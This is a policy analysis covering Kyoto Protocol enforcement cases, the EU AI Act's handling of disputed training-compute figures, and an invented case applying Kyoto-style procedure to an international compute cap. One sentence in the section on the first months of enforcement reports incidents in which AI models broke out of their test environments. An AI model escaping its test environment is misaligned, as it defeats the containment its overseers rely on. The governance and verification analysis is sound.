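Some countries faced no case because nobody with the power to open one did so. Luxembourg's fourth national communication, a general report on climate policy, was due at the start of 2006, and the UNFCCC's draft of the Committee's 2009 annual report still lists it as missing. The Committee itself could only express concern.

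In 2006 South Africa, writing for the developing countries' group known as the G77 and China, complained that fifteen industrialised countries, including Germany, France, Canada and Russia, had not submitted progress reports. The members of the Facilitative Branch could not agree whether a letter on behalf of a group counted as a submission by a party, and the complaint lapsed except against Latvia and Slovenia. Those two had by then sent their reports, and the branch formally decided not to proceed against them. Governments made no second attempt in the years that followed. Diplomats had little to gain from accusing a trading partner over its statistics, so in practice the review teams chose the cases.

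No organisation outside government used its right to send the Branch information in the Greek or the Canadian case.

### Reviewers as advisers

The Branch could call expert advisers, and it often chose them from the review team whose report was in dispute. That team supplied two of the four advisers in the Greek case, two of the four in the Canadian case and all three in the Croatian case. Across these cases and those of Bulgaria, Ukraine and Slovakia, members of the disputed review team filled eleven of the twenty adviser places.

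There were practical reasons for this. The Branch worked to a short timetable, and someone who had written the review report could answer questions that a newcomer would have needed weeks to research. Since nobody prosecuted the case, someone also had to explain the report to the members. Experts were also scarce. Tatiana Tugui of Moldova was listed as an adviser in both the Greek and Canadian cases, the only two the Branch heard in 2008.

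The reviewers did not simply defend their reports, either, since they were among the advisers whose opinions helped Canada and Slovakia.

The arrangement was still poor because it asked people to judge their own work. UNFCCC's annual report for 2008 reproduces the questions that the Branch sent in advance to its advisers in the Greek case. One was whether different review teams applied their methods uniformly. Unequal treatment became Greece's main complaint about the review, and two of the four people asked had carried out that review. The Branch took no outside legal advice in any of these cases, and in the Croatian case it invited no outsider at all, even though the dispute was about how to read a treaty.

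The Branch could have kept most of the benefit by hearing the reviewers as witnesses, who would explain and defend their report in front of the country, and reserving the advisers' places for people with no part in it. Nothing in the procedures prevented this, though the Branch would have needed a few more experts from a pool that was already too small.

Money and attendance also affected the members' own independence. The UN climate budget covered travel only for members from developing countries and countries in transition, so the others needed someone else to pay, presumably their governments. The Committee asked every year for funding for all members, and in 2012 called it essential to their full independence, but the parties kept the old practice. At four of the Branch's six meetings between November 2011 and October 2012, too few members came for a quorum, so the secretariat had to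 collect votes electronically even to adopt the agenda.

Part of the Committee's work relied on voluntary contributions, mostly from industrialised countries whose accounts were themselves under review. The Committee sought €417,700 for 2012 and 2013, and by July 2012 it had received $44,236, all from Japan. The sums are too small to suggest that anyone bought influence, but they show how little governments were willing to spend on a body that could shut them out of a far more valuable market. Experts who advised the Branch also had no legal immunity for their advice, a gap that the Committee raised in 2008.

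### Uneven reviews

From 2008, the Committee repeatedly raised concerns that review teams were inconsistent with one another and that there were too few reviewers. In March 2012 the vice-chairpersons of both branches attended a meeting of lead reviewers, and that autumn the Committee proposed a joint workshop for early 2013 if it could find the money. One purpose of the workshop was to agree on what consistency meant.

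The cases give some reason to think the worry about uneven treatment was justified. Earlier teams had found many of Bulgaria's faults and issued recommendations, but the 2009 team opened a case over much the same system. The Branch added to the unevenness by suspending Ukraine but not Slovakia.

The rules set no threshold for a faulty system and each visit lasted about a week, so a later team could disagree with an earlier one without anyone having made a mistake.

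No body could correct the differences. The Branch said it had no mandate to do so. The full Committee could discuss consistency, but it could not reopen a review and had no authority over the reviewers. The Branch could at least have compared the report in front of it with reports on other countries before deciding whether a fault was serious, starting with the secretariat's 2008 synthesis. Its members chose instead to treat each case separately.

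The initial reviews of 39 parties led to three cases, and the inventories submitted in 2010 led to three more in a single year. Stricter reviewing probably explains some of the variation between years. It would have been reasonable in 2010, because those inventories were the first to cover a year of the commitment period.

### Scholars' verdicts

The most detailed favourable assessments come from two people who chaired the Branch. Sebastian Oberthür became chairperson in February 2008, in time for the Greek and Canadian hearings, and René Lefeber, who cast the only vote against the Greek decision, became chairperson in 2012. In *Holding countries to account*, Oberthür and Lefeber (2010) traced the system's rules from a single enabling article in the Protocol down to working arrangements that the Committee wrote for itself. In *Das System der Erfüllungskontrolle des Kyoto-Protokolls*, Oberthür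 and Lefeber (2012) called the system a landmark in environmental governance. They argued that eight cases had proved that the Branch could resolve non-compliance, and they saw the inactivity of the Facilitative Branch as the main weakness.

The authors' position may have influenced their assessment, especially as the weakness they single out lay in the other branch. But the record mostly supports their central claim. All six suspended countries eventually satisfied the Branch, and Slovakia's case closed in 2013. The abstract's figure of eight cases doesn't show whether the Branch resolved the problems or only recorded that the countries had done so.

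Other legal scholars have viewed the Branch's procedure favourably but have been more critical of how cases reached it. Their strongest example is Bulgaria. Reviewers knew about its problems long before anyone opened a case, and by the time one was opened, two and a half years of the commitment period were left. The Branch could also have involved the Facilitative Branch, which existed to give the kind of practical help Bulgaria lacked, but it did not. Scholars have also criticised the system's transparency. The Branch broadcast its hearings online, but members' working drafts and electronic exchanges stayed private, which made the discussions hard to follow.

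A more basic objection to sanctions predates all of the cases. IPCC (2007) described a dispute between lawyers who favoured helping countries to comply and lawyers who favoured penalties. It cited Shinya Murase's argument that adversarial elements such as sanctions were highly undesirable in a treaty that covered only about a third of world emissions, presumably because they could deter countries from joining or staying. Suspension does not seem to have driven countries out, since none of the six suspended countries left the Protocol. The one country that left had never been suspended, but it faced a much larger penalty for missing its target. The record therefore gives some support to Murase's worry about penalties for missed targets, but little to the same worry about suspending trading rights over bad accounts.

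*The Treaty Compliance Challenge* (Gillenwater 2010) calls it "narrow and wrongheaded" to treat Kyoto as a total failure. The enforcement cases fit that argument fairly well. Even where its emissions targets demanded little, the Protocol achieved something by making a group of governments submit their statistics to outsiders and rebuild the offices that produced them.

### Did suspension work, and on whom?

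Every suspended country repaired the fault or gave up its claim, but much of the pressure to do so seems to have come from the published review report and the hearing to follow, not from suspension itself. Bulgaria and Ukraine had started their repairs before the Branch suspended them, and Canada had ordered its registry before its case opened.

The three cases without a suspension took longer to close than the median suspension lasted (about 265 days). Slovakia's closed 321 days after the final decision and Ukraine's second case after 364, while Monaco's ran for more than a year. This is weak evidence that losing access to the market made countries act faster, because the Branch kept Slovakia's case open to wait for a routine review and the three cases involved very different faults.

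Suspension was more reliable as protection for buyers. It stopped a country from selling further units while its accounts were in doubt, whether or not the country corrected them. It did not affect units already sold, and Ukraine could keep selling for more than four months after the review report before it was suspended.

Suspension could put pressure on any country that intended to use the market. Among governments, it mattered almost only to sellers. Bulgaria, Romania and Ukraine had large surpluses and lost income or time, while Greece lost almost nothing. Croatia was the exception because it expected to need units, which gave it a reason to settle that no seller had. Among companies, suspension also affected buyers, because it cut off Bulgarian factories that needed to buy allowances abroad. It would have put no pressure on Canada, which did not plan to buy units to meet its target.

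The third common claim, that the Branch mostly caught smaller or formerly communist countries, is half right. Ukraine and Canada, both large emitters, also came before it. The pattern for countries in transition is much clearer. In 2008 the Protocol's industrialised parties, excluding the European Community, were 14 countries in transition and 24 others. Six of the 14 came before the Branch over the first period's initial reports and inventories, compared with two of the 24. Of the six countries suspended, five were in transition.

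Weak administration explains some of this, as the Bulgarian and Ukrainian inventories showed. Such countries had also lost many of the records needed for a consistent series from the late 1980s. Reviewers may also have been quicker to doubt a ministry in Sofia than one in a richer capital. Testing this would mean checking whether they passed comparable faults in western European inventories. Greece's unnamed examples cannot settle the question, and the secretariat's 2008 synthesis summarised what reviewers had written, so it could not reveal faults they had let pass.

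## How the EU handles a disputed training-compute figure

No treaty limits training compute, but the European Union's AI Act already makes some of a developer's legal duties depend on it. The Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into other companies' products. Any provider that places such a model on the EU market must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It must also document the model, unless the model is open-source and meets certain conditions. If the model poses "systemic risk", the exemption does not apply, and the provider must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against cyberattack.

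Under Article 51, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers can exceed this threshold by any amount if they accept the duties it triggers.

A disputed figure matters mainly when it is near the threshold. The Austrian regulator RTR estimated that Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3 405B, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. Even a large error would leave the model above the threshold.

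### What providers have to count

The European Commission, the EU's executive, explained how to count training compute in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission will base its enforcement on these guidelines, but they do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

For the 10²⁵ threshold, providers add up all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including:

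- the main training run and later fine-tuning;
- the generation of synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the provider discards;
- the compute behind any existing model weights that the provider merges into the new model.

They can leave out:

- evaluations and other purely diagnostic tests;
- exploratory research, and experiments in data generation that fail;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score the main model's answers;
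- the training of a larger "parent" model from which they distil a smaller one.

Some of these distinctions could be hard to check. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, but if it discards the whole batch because the experiment failed, none of it does. To verify the total, an outsider would have to know why the provider discarded the data.

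A provider could also dispute whether training after release counts. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main training run, even after release, as part of the same model, and tells providers to keep tracking their compute. A model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would thus cross the threshold if its provider later used another 3 × 10²⁴ to improve it. But the provider could point out that recital 111 of the Act, on which the Commission relies, refers to methods for enhancing a model "prior to deployment".

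### The formulas and the 30 per cent margin

Providers can estimate the total from their hardware or from the model's design. The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of processors, L the seconds of use, H the peak speed of each processor in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that speed achieved. If a developer runs 5,000 processors, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, for 50 days at 50 per cent utilisation, the total is 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the threshold. At 46 per cent, it is 0.99 × 10²⁵, just below.

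The other method estimates training compute, C, with the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D, which works for dense transformers, a common type of large language model. P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, used in training. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, the formula gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

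The guidelines let providers use any method if the result is, "in the providers' best judgement", accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report. Providers must also document their assumptions and uncertainties.

The margin applies to the accuracy of the estimate and does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10²⁵. A provider that estimates 1.1 × 10²⁵ must notify the Commission even though the true figure could be 0.77 × 10²⁵, while one that estimates 0.9 × 10²⁵ does not have to, even though the true figure could be 1.17 × 10²⁵. For any estimate between about 0.77 and 1.43 × 10²⁵, the true figure could be on either side of the threshold. The guidelines contain no instruction to round up in such cases, whereas Kyoto reviewers deliberately set their replacement figures at levels unfavourable to the country.

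The margin also doesn't resolve disagreements about which compute to count. A provider that wrongly excludes a quarter of its compute as exploratory research has misread the rules, however precisely it measured the rest.

### When the figure is missing

The guidelines contain a default figure only for a company that modifies another company's model. The modifier normally becomes the provider of the new version if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If it does not know that figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead sets the cutoff at a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for others.

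This default is usually strict. A third of Llama 3 405B's estimated training compute is 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but a modifier that did not know the original figure would become a provider at about a quarter of that amount.

A provider with gaps in its own records must estimate the missing figures and explain its method. The Commission has no list of replacement methods like the one Kyoto reviewers used. But when deciding whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk, it can, under Annex XIII of the Act, infer training compute from the training run's estimated cost, duration or energy use. It can also demand documents under Article 91 and, if these are insufficient, evaluate the model under Article 92.

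An evaluation may help little with the count. Someone with access to the weights can count the parameters, but the number of training tokens is in the developer's records. For Llama 3 405B, the approximation implies roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, which nobody could confirm from the weights alone.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, considers both ways of estimating compute. According to its abstract, it discusses the difficulty of applying them to complex model designs and calls for standard methods. Without such methods, a provider and the Commission could reach different totals from the same logs.

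### From notification to a decision

A provider has to estimate its total training compute before the main training run starts, since it will already have planned how much computing capacity to use. Under Article 52, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It reports the figure to two significant digits and describes its method. If the first estimate falls below the threshold, it has to monitor its compute in case the total rises above it.

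The guidelines require early notification when crossing the threshold is "reasonably likely", a standard that is open to dispute. Erben and colleagues proposed that providers notify when they commit resources to the main training run. They also asked for clearer guidance on how certain a provider must be of crossing the threshold.

When a provider notifies the Commission that its model meets the threshold, it can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It can submit benchmark results or forecasts, and details such as the model's size and training methods. The provider bears the burden of proof, and if it disputes the presumption about the model's capabilities, its evidence must "manifestly" call that presumption into question. Planned safety measures do not help its case, because the Commission regards them as ways of managing a risk that still exists.

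The standard for "most advanced" rises as models improve, so it should become easier over time to argue that a model slightly above 10²⁵ FLOP does not meet it, unless the Commission changes the threshold. It can do that through secondary legislation.

Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and let it see the file. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the provider has to meet the extra duties in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The Commission can reverse its acceptance if the facts change substantially or the provider's information proves wrong or incomplete.

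If a provider fails to make a required notification, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider. It can also designate a model without a notification, using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, capabilities, number of users and compute. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts that advises it. Under Article 90, the panel can raise an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. The second ground would cover a doubtful compute figure.

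### Contesting the count

The Act gives providers a procedure for contesting what a compute count implies, but a provider that uses it has already accepted that its model meets the threshold. There is no procedure for contesting the count itself, which is reasonable in most cases because the provider produced the number. A dispute about the number would start if a provider did not notify the Commission because it had concluded that its model was below the threshold, and the Commission disagreed.

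| Route | What the provider can dispute | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments with the notification | Whether the model poses systemic risk | With the notification |
| Hearing before the Commission designates an unnotified model | The count and its consequences | Before the decision |
| Request for reassessment | Whether the model still poses systemic risk | At least six months after designation |
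| Reply to preliminary findings before a fine | The count and any other alleged breach | At least 21 days to reply |
| Action before the EU's General Court | The legality of the decision, including factual errors | Within two months |

Reassessment would be of little use to a provider that had lost a dispute over its compute figure. It applies only to designations based on Annex XIII, and the provider must give new reasons that have arisen since the decision, so a counting error that was there from the start would not qualify.

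Article 52 does not provide for a hearing before designation, so the right to one comes from the general right to be heard in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The most detailed rules are for proceedings that could lead to a fine, and they are set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). After the Commission issues preliminary findings, the provider can reply in writing, submit evidence and see the documents behind the findings. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file. A provider therefore has its best opportunity to defend its compute figure when the Commission is already considering a fine.

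The provider can ask the EU courts to annul the decision, but the classification stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. On complex technical assessments, judges usually intervene only if the Commission has made a manifest error. They do check whether the facts were accurate, so a dispute about the number of processors or tokens might receive closer scrutiny than one about a model's capabilities. The court can also cancel, reduce or increase any fine the Commission has imposed.

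Even if a provider shows that its model was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Commission could still designate the model as posing systemic risk under Annex XIII. Kyoto's accounting had no similar fallback.

### The 2026 amendments

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026. It did not change the classification procedure. The European Commission's *Article 52* page marks the Omnibus's changes and shows none in that article. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the Omnibus does not suspend or defer the obligations for general-purpose models.

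The main delays concern high-risk AI systems, such as those used in employment or education. The Omnibus also widened the powers of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. According to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the Office is solely responsible for AI systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. This affects the supervision of products such as chatbots, not how providers count compute.

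The July implementing regulation, which matters more for disputes, lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. If the Commission appoints outside experts for an evaluation, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. But the regulation covers only evaluations and fines, so disputes under Article 52 still depend on the guidelines and general EU law.

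### The first months of enforcement

Before August 2026, the Commission depended largely on companies' goodwill. In May, OpenAI offered it access to a new cybersecurity model, but the Commission still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos after four or five meetings with the company, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand access, restrict models and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit responsible for evaluations has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission may have to wait to pursue some cases involving older models.

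The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The earlier date seems more likely, because 29 August was a Saturday. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU technology commissioner, confirmed the first use of these investigatory powers but did not name the recipients.

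One set of requests asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mätzler adds that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The requests were still legally binding, because a provider that ignores an Article 91 request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine.

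etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) linked the requests to incidents in which AI models had broken out of their test environments. It also reported that the Commission was building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself. By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies, including some from Chinese companies, and the requests did not in themselves establish any breach, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

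None of these accounts mentions a dispute over a compute figure or a provider that has contested its model's classification. Such a dispute could easily stay private, because the Commission has to protect providers' business secrets. Article 52 requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but a model whose provider had successfully contested its classification would not appear there.

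## A disputed compute declaration taken through the Kyoto procedure

No treaty limits training compute, so no state has yet had to defend a compute declaration before an international body. Governments don't seem close to agreeing on a limit. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed slowing the development of the most advanced models. President Trump rejected a slowdown, according to *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026), and Amodei conceded that a verifiable limit covering the United States and China might not be achievable.

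Other recent commitments are much looser than a cap. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports an understanding about major military decisions, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that six governments and ten AI companies have backed a "Paris call" on AI safety. The United States and China have not signed it, and its enforcement is unclear. Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, but UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying only a law could make every company comply.

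### How the proposals would settle a disputed count

Researchers have gone further than governments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work on superhuman AI until it is safe, has published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A state would have to report any run above 10²² FLOP before it began, with the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China would be present at the data centre, and either could refuse approval.

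A party that doubted another's conduct would send it a notice. The accused state would have to acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues borrowed this step from the Chemical Weapons Convention but shortened its ten-day limit because AI moves quickly. If the explanation did not settle the matter, the case would go to an Executive Council, made up at first of the United States and China. The Council could hold closed technical sessions. If it found a violation, it could order extra monitoring, demand the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which range up to military strikes.

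The draft sets no deadline for the Council's decision. The Council also acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Under Kyoto, an accused country's representatives had to leave the room when the Enforcement Branch took its decision. Before a run, the consensus rule has the opposite effect, because either country can stop the run if it has doubts. The draft is therefore most powerful at the approval stage.

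Other authors have mostly not addressed disputes. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors and five include reporting of compute use, but only three include rerunning declared work to check it. Their comparison covers technical mechanisms but not the institutions that would resolve disputes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also leaves out enforcement. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the international proposals are still at the conceptual or early negotiation stage and depend on technical mechanisms that are not ready for this use.

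The proposals discussed here take their precedents mainly from arms control. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) draws on the chemical weapons treaty, among others. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how states leave eight treaties, including the Paris Agreement and the ozone treaties, but not Kyoto. Kyoto belongs among these precedents because emissions and training compute are measured in similar ways. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot count the operations in a finished training run by looking at it. As with emissions, they have to calculate the number from records, most of which the accused side keeps.

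### An invented case near the cap

Suppose a treaty caps every training run at 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold the EU uses. A developer trains a model for 30 days on 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At peak speed the run would take 2.59 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Chips average less than their peak speed because they spend time waiting for data and for one another, so the actual total depends on utilisation.

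| Utilisation | Total (FLOP) | Against the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 35 per cent (the state's declaration) | 0.91 × 10²⁵ | Below |
| 38.6 per cent | 1.00 × 10²⁵ | On the line |
| 40 per cent (the reviewers' estimate) | 1.04 × 10²⁵ | Above |

The two sides' counts differ by 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than Scher and colleagues would permit for an entire run. But by the reviewers' count, the run crossed the cap only about a day before it finished.

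The reviewers have the harder case to prove, because there is no breach if the true total is 4 per cent below their estimate, while it would have to be 10 per cent above the state's figure to create one. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for companies to publish how they use their chips, argues that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies tried to cheat. If auditors could measure FLOP that accurately, they could clear a state that had correctly declared 35 per cent, but a reading of 40 per cent would not settle whether there was a breach.

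The treaty would also need to define what counts as an operation. Scher and colleagues count operations in the number format used or as 16-bit equivalents, whichever total is higher. Their arithmetic implies that Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about twice as many operations per second in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one. If the developer had trained in 8-bit at 35 per cent of that higher peak, the total would be 1.8 × 10²⁵, and the argument over utilisation would hardly matter.

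### The case by date

In this example, the run starts on 1 March 2028 and the reviewers are already at the data centre. They finish their report in two weeks, whereas Kyoto's reviewers could take up to a year. The bureau forwards the question in two days, as it did in the Canadian case. Each later step takes the full time that Kyoto's expedited procedure allowed.

| Date in 2028 | Step | State of the run |
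|---|---|---|
| 1 March | State declares 0.91 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Starts |
| 15 March | Reviewers report 1.04 × 10²⁵ and raise a question of implementation | Half finished |
| 17 March | Bureau sends the question to the Branch | Still running |
| 31 March | Branch decides to proceed and notifies the state | Ended the day before |
| 14 April | Last day for the state to request a hearing | |
| 28 April | State's written submission | |
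| 12 May | Hearing and preliminary finding | |
| 9 June | State's further submission | |
| 23 June | Final decision | Over for 85 days |

A breach of the cap could have taken even longer to decide. Its nearest Kyoto equivalent, a breach of an emissions target, went through the slower ordinary procedure, which could have lasted until 17 November.

At the preliminary examination, the reviewers would need only enough evidence to support their question, and power readings from the data centre would probably suffice. The state would naturally include the developer's logs in its written submission. Any rerun of part of the training would have to finish before the hearing, because the preliminary finding is due the same day. The state would then have four weeks, as Greece did, to answer the Branch's remaining doubts.

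### Evidence for 35 or 40 per cent

The developer would hold most of the useful evidence, so the state would need a domestic law that lets it demand the records.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training logs | Developer | Steps taken and tokens processed | The developer could have altered them |
| Chip records | State's register, chip sellers, cloud companies | That 10,000 chips were there for 30 days | They give no utilisation figure |
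| Power readings | Reviewers' sensors, electricity supplier | Roughly how hard the chips worked | Nobody can yet convert them reliably into FLOP |
| Saved copies of the model, with a rerun | Developer, and a computing cluster that both sides trust | Whether the declared steps lead from one copy to the next | Exact replay is difficult |

The chip records are the easiest to confirm. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, states would give the treaty's technical body a register of the chips in their larger clusters, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites proposals for chip sellers to report transfers and for cloud companies to report how much compute their customers use. The two sides in this case already agree about the chips and the dates, so these records would not settle their dispute.

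The reviewers would probably have based their 40 per cent figure on power readings. But a chip also draws power while it moves data or waits, so the same reading fits a range of utilisation figures. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists converting power to utilisation as an open research problem. The conversion requires predicting the best utilisation a given workload could achieve on a given cluster, and the power it would draw.

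Logs and saved copies are better evidence because they don't depend on utilisation. The European Commission approximates compute from parameters and tokens. Under that method, a model with 300 billion parameters would have needed 5.0 trillion tokens to reach the state's figure and 5.8 trillion to reach the reviewers'. If the reviewers are right, about one token in eight is missing from the logs.

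Developers save copies of a model as they train it. Reviewers could pick two consecutive copies at random, start from the earlier one and rerun the steps the developer declared. If the developer had left out an eighth of the work, the rerun should stop short of the later copy. With 100 trusted chips, a hundredth of the original cluster, rerunning a thousandth of the 30-day run would take about three days.

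According to *OVIG* (2026), a replay gives more direct evidence than tests on the finished model, but exact replay is hard with the optimised software used for large-scale training. *OVIG* instead proposes a boundary for harmless numerical differences. A state could argue that a mismatch fell inside this boundary, though an eighth of the work seems too much to hide there.

A rerun would not show what else the chips did. The missing 5 points might have gone to failed attempts or generating training data, and the two sides might disagree about whether that compute counts, as a company and the European Commission could. As a remedy, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the inspecting side record a timestamped hash of all traffic in and out of the data centre. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The developer would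 later have to show that its declared work matched the hashes, which would also make the logs hard to rewrite.

If the logs and the rerun both gave 5.0 trillion tokens, the state would win with its own evidence, as Slovakia did over road transport. If the best estimate were 38 per cent, plus or minus 2 points, no procedure could determine whether the run was over the threshold.

### What carries over

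Judging the record-keeping system as well as the number would help most in that last situation. The Branch could still find out whether the developer had kept its logs, whether anyone outside the training team had checked them and whether the state had the power to demand them. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or define it as a breach in its own right. But Kyoto's reviewers mostly dealt with missing staff and lost data. A competent state that wanted to cheat would keep tidy records, and the Kyoto cases offer little guidance on catching it.

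Conservative replacement figures need more care, because under a cap they can make a lawful run unlawful. Kyoto's conservativeness factors took away at most part of Slovakia's surplus. But multiplying the state's declared total by 1.12, the factor for methane from road transport, would raise it to 1.02 × 10²⁵ and put the state in breach, without any evidence that the declaration was wrong.

They would work better for deciding in advance how long a run may last. Scher and colleagues call 50 per cent utilisation "realistic but optimistic", so it could serve as the default for a developer without good records. The default would allow 23 days of training on these 10,000 chips. The reviewers' figure of 40 per cent would allow almost 29 days, and a developer that proved 35 per cent would be allowed 33. Good records could therefore gain a developer up to ten days of training, and a developer without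 them would not have to be found in breach.

The principle of setting short deadlines carries over, but Kyoto's own deadlines are too long for this case. Under the deadlines in the draft by Scher and colleagues, a notice on 15 March would require an explanation by 20 March, with ten days of the run left. The Branch would then have about nine days before the run crossed the cap by the reviewers' count. That is enough time for a small rerun if the trusted chips are ready, but not for a hearing with two rounds of written argument.

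The suspended right should be one that every state values. Countries suspended under Kyoto lost access to emissions trading, which meant little to Canada, and a ban on importing chips would mean little to a state that makes its own. Permission to start new training runs would matter to any state with a serious AI industry. Suspending it would be harder to enforce, though, because a state can start a training run alone, whereas a sale of emission units needed a buyer and passed through a central log. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes revocable licences, without which chips would stop or slow down. This would work well if the hardware existed. The suspension could also apply to one cluster or developer, so that other companies would not suffer as Bulgaria's cement plants did.

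The fresh check before reinstatement carries over best, because compute, unlike past emissions, can be tested again. Reviewers could watch the same code run on the same chips for a day while both sides measured utilisation. The developer might slow the code down, but the timestamps in its original logs would reveal this. The check would need a deadline, because few governments would accept a penalty that could make them lose their lead while they waited for a visit. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and the median Kyoto suspension lasted longer than that.

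### When the run is already over

A country that missed its Kyoto target could buy units afterwards to cover the shortfall, but a state that has exceeded a compute cap cannot undo the extra computation, and the developer still has the model.

Kyoto's penalty, which deducts 1.3 times the excess from the next allowance, would be weak. In the invented case, the state would lose 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or less than a day and a half of training. Ordering the developer to delete the model would be a stronger penalty in theory, but nobody could be sure that no copies remained.

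A much better response is to act before the run crosses the cap. On 15 March the Branch, or the reviewers themselves, could order the run to stop after 28 days unless the state proved its figure first. The total would then be below the cap by either side's count, and if the state's figure was correct, it would lose two days of training. The 14-week procedure could follow without much harm, because nothing irreversible would happen in the meantime. This approach requires inspectors on site and meters that work during the run.

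Reviewers from a rival state could abuse such a power by objecting to every run. One safeguard, based on Kyoto's rule on default eligibility, would be to let a run continue if the reviewers had not backed up their objection by a fixed date.

Counting chip-hours would remove this dispute, because both sides agree on the figure of 7.2 million. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log their use in GPU-hours and publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, checked by an outside auditor. But a developer at 50 per cent utilisation would get 43 per cent more training from the same allowance of chip-hours than one at 35 per cent. There would also be new disputes over how to compare different chips.

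### Hidden chips, secret evidence and scarce reviewers

Kyoto's procedure tested what a country had declared, so a state that meant to exceed the cap could run the extra work on undeclared chips. About 1,430 of them, running for the same month at 35 per cent, would perform as many operations as are in dispute. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres with about 10,000 or more H100-equivalent chips but might miss smaller ones. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide to the companies that own them.

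The Kyoto procedure does not answer this objection. Tracking chips from the factory would help with new chips, and whistleblowers and surprise inspections would help with old ones. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which examines how long an AI agreement can stay verifiable, notes that each country would still have an incentive to advance secretly. Its test case is Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a five-year pause with declared compute and audited clusters. A Kyoto-style tribunal could be only one part of such a system.

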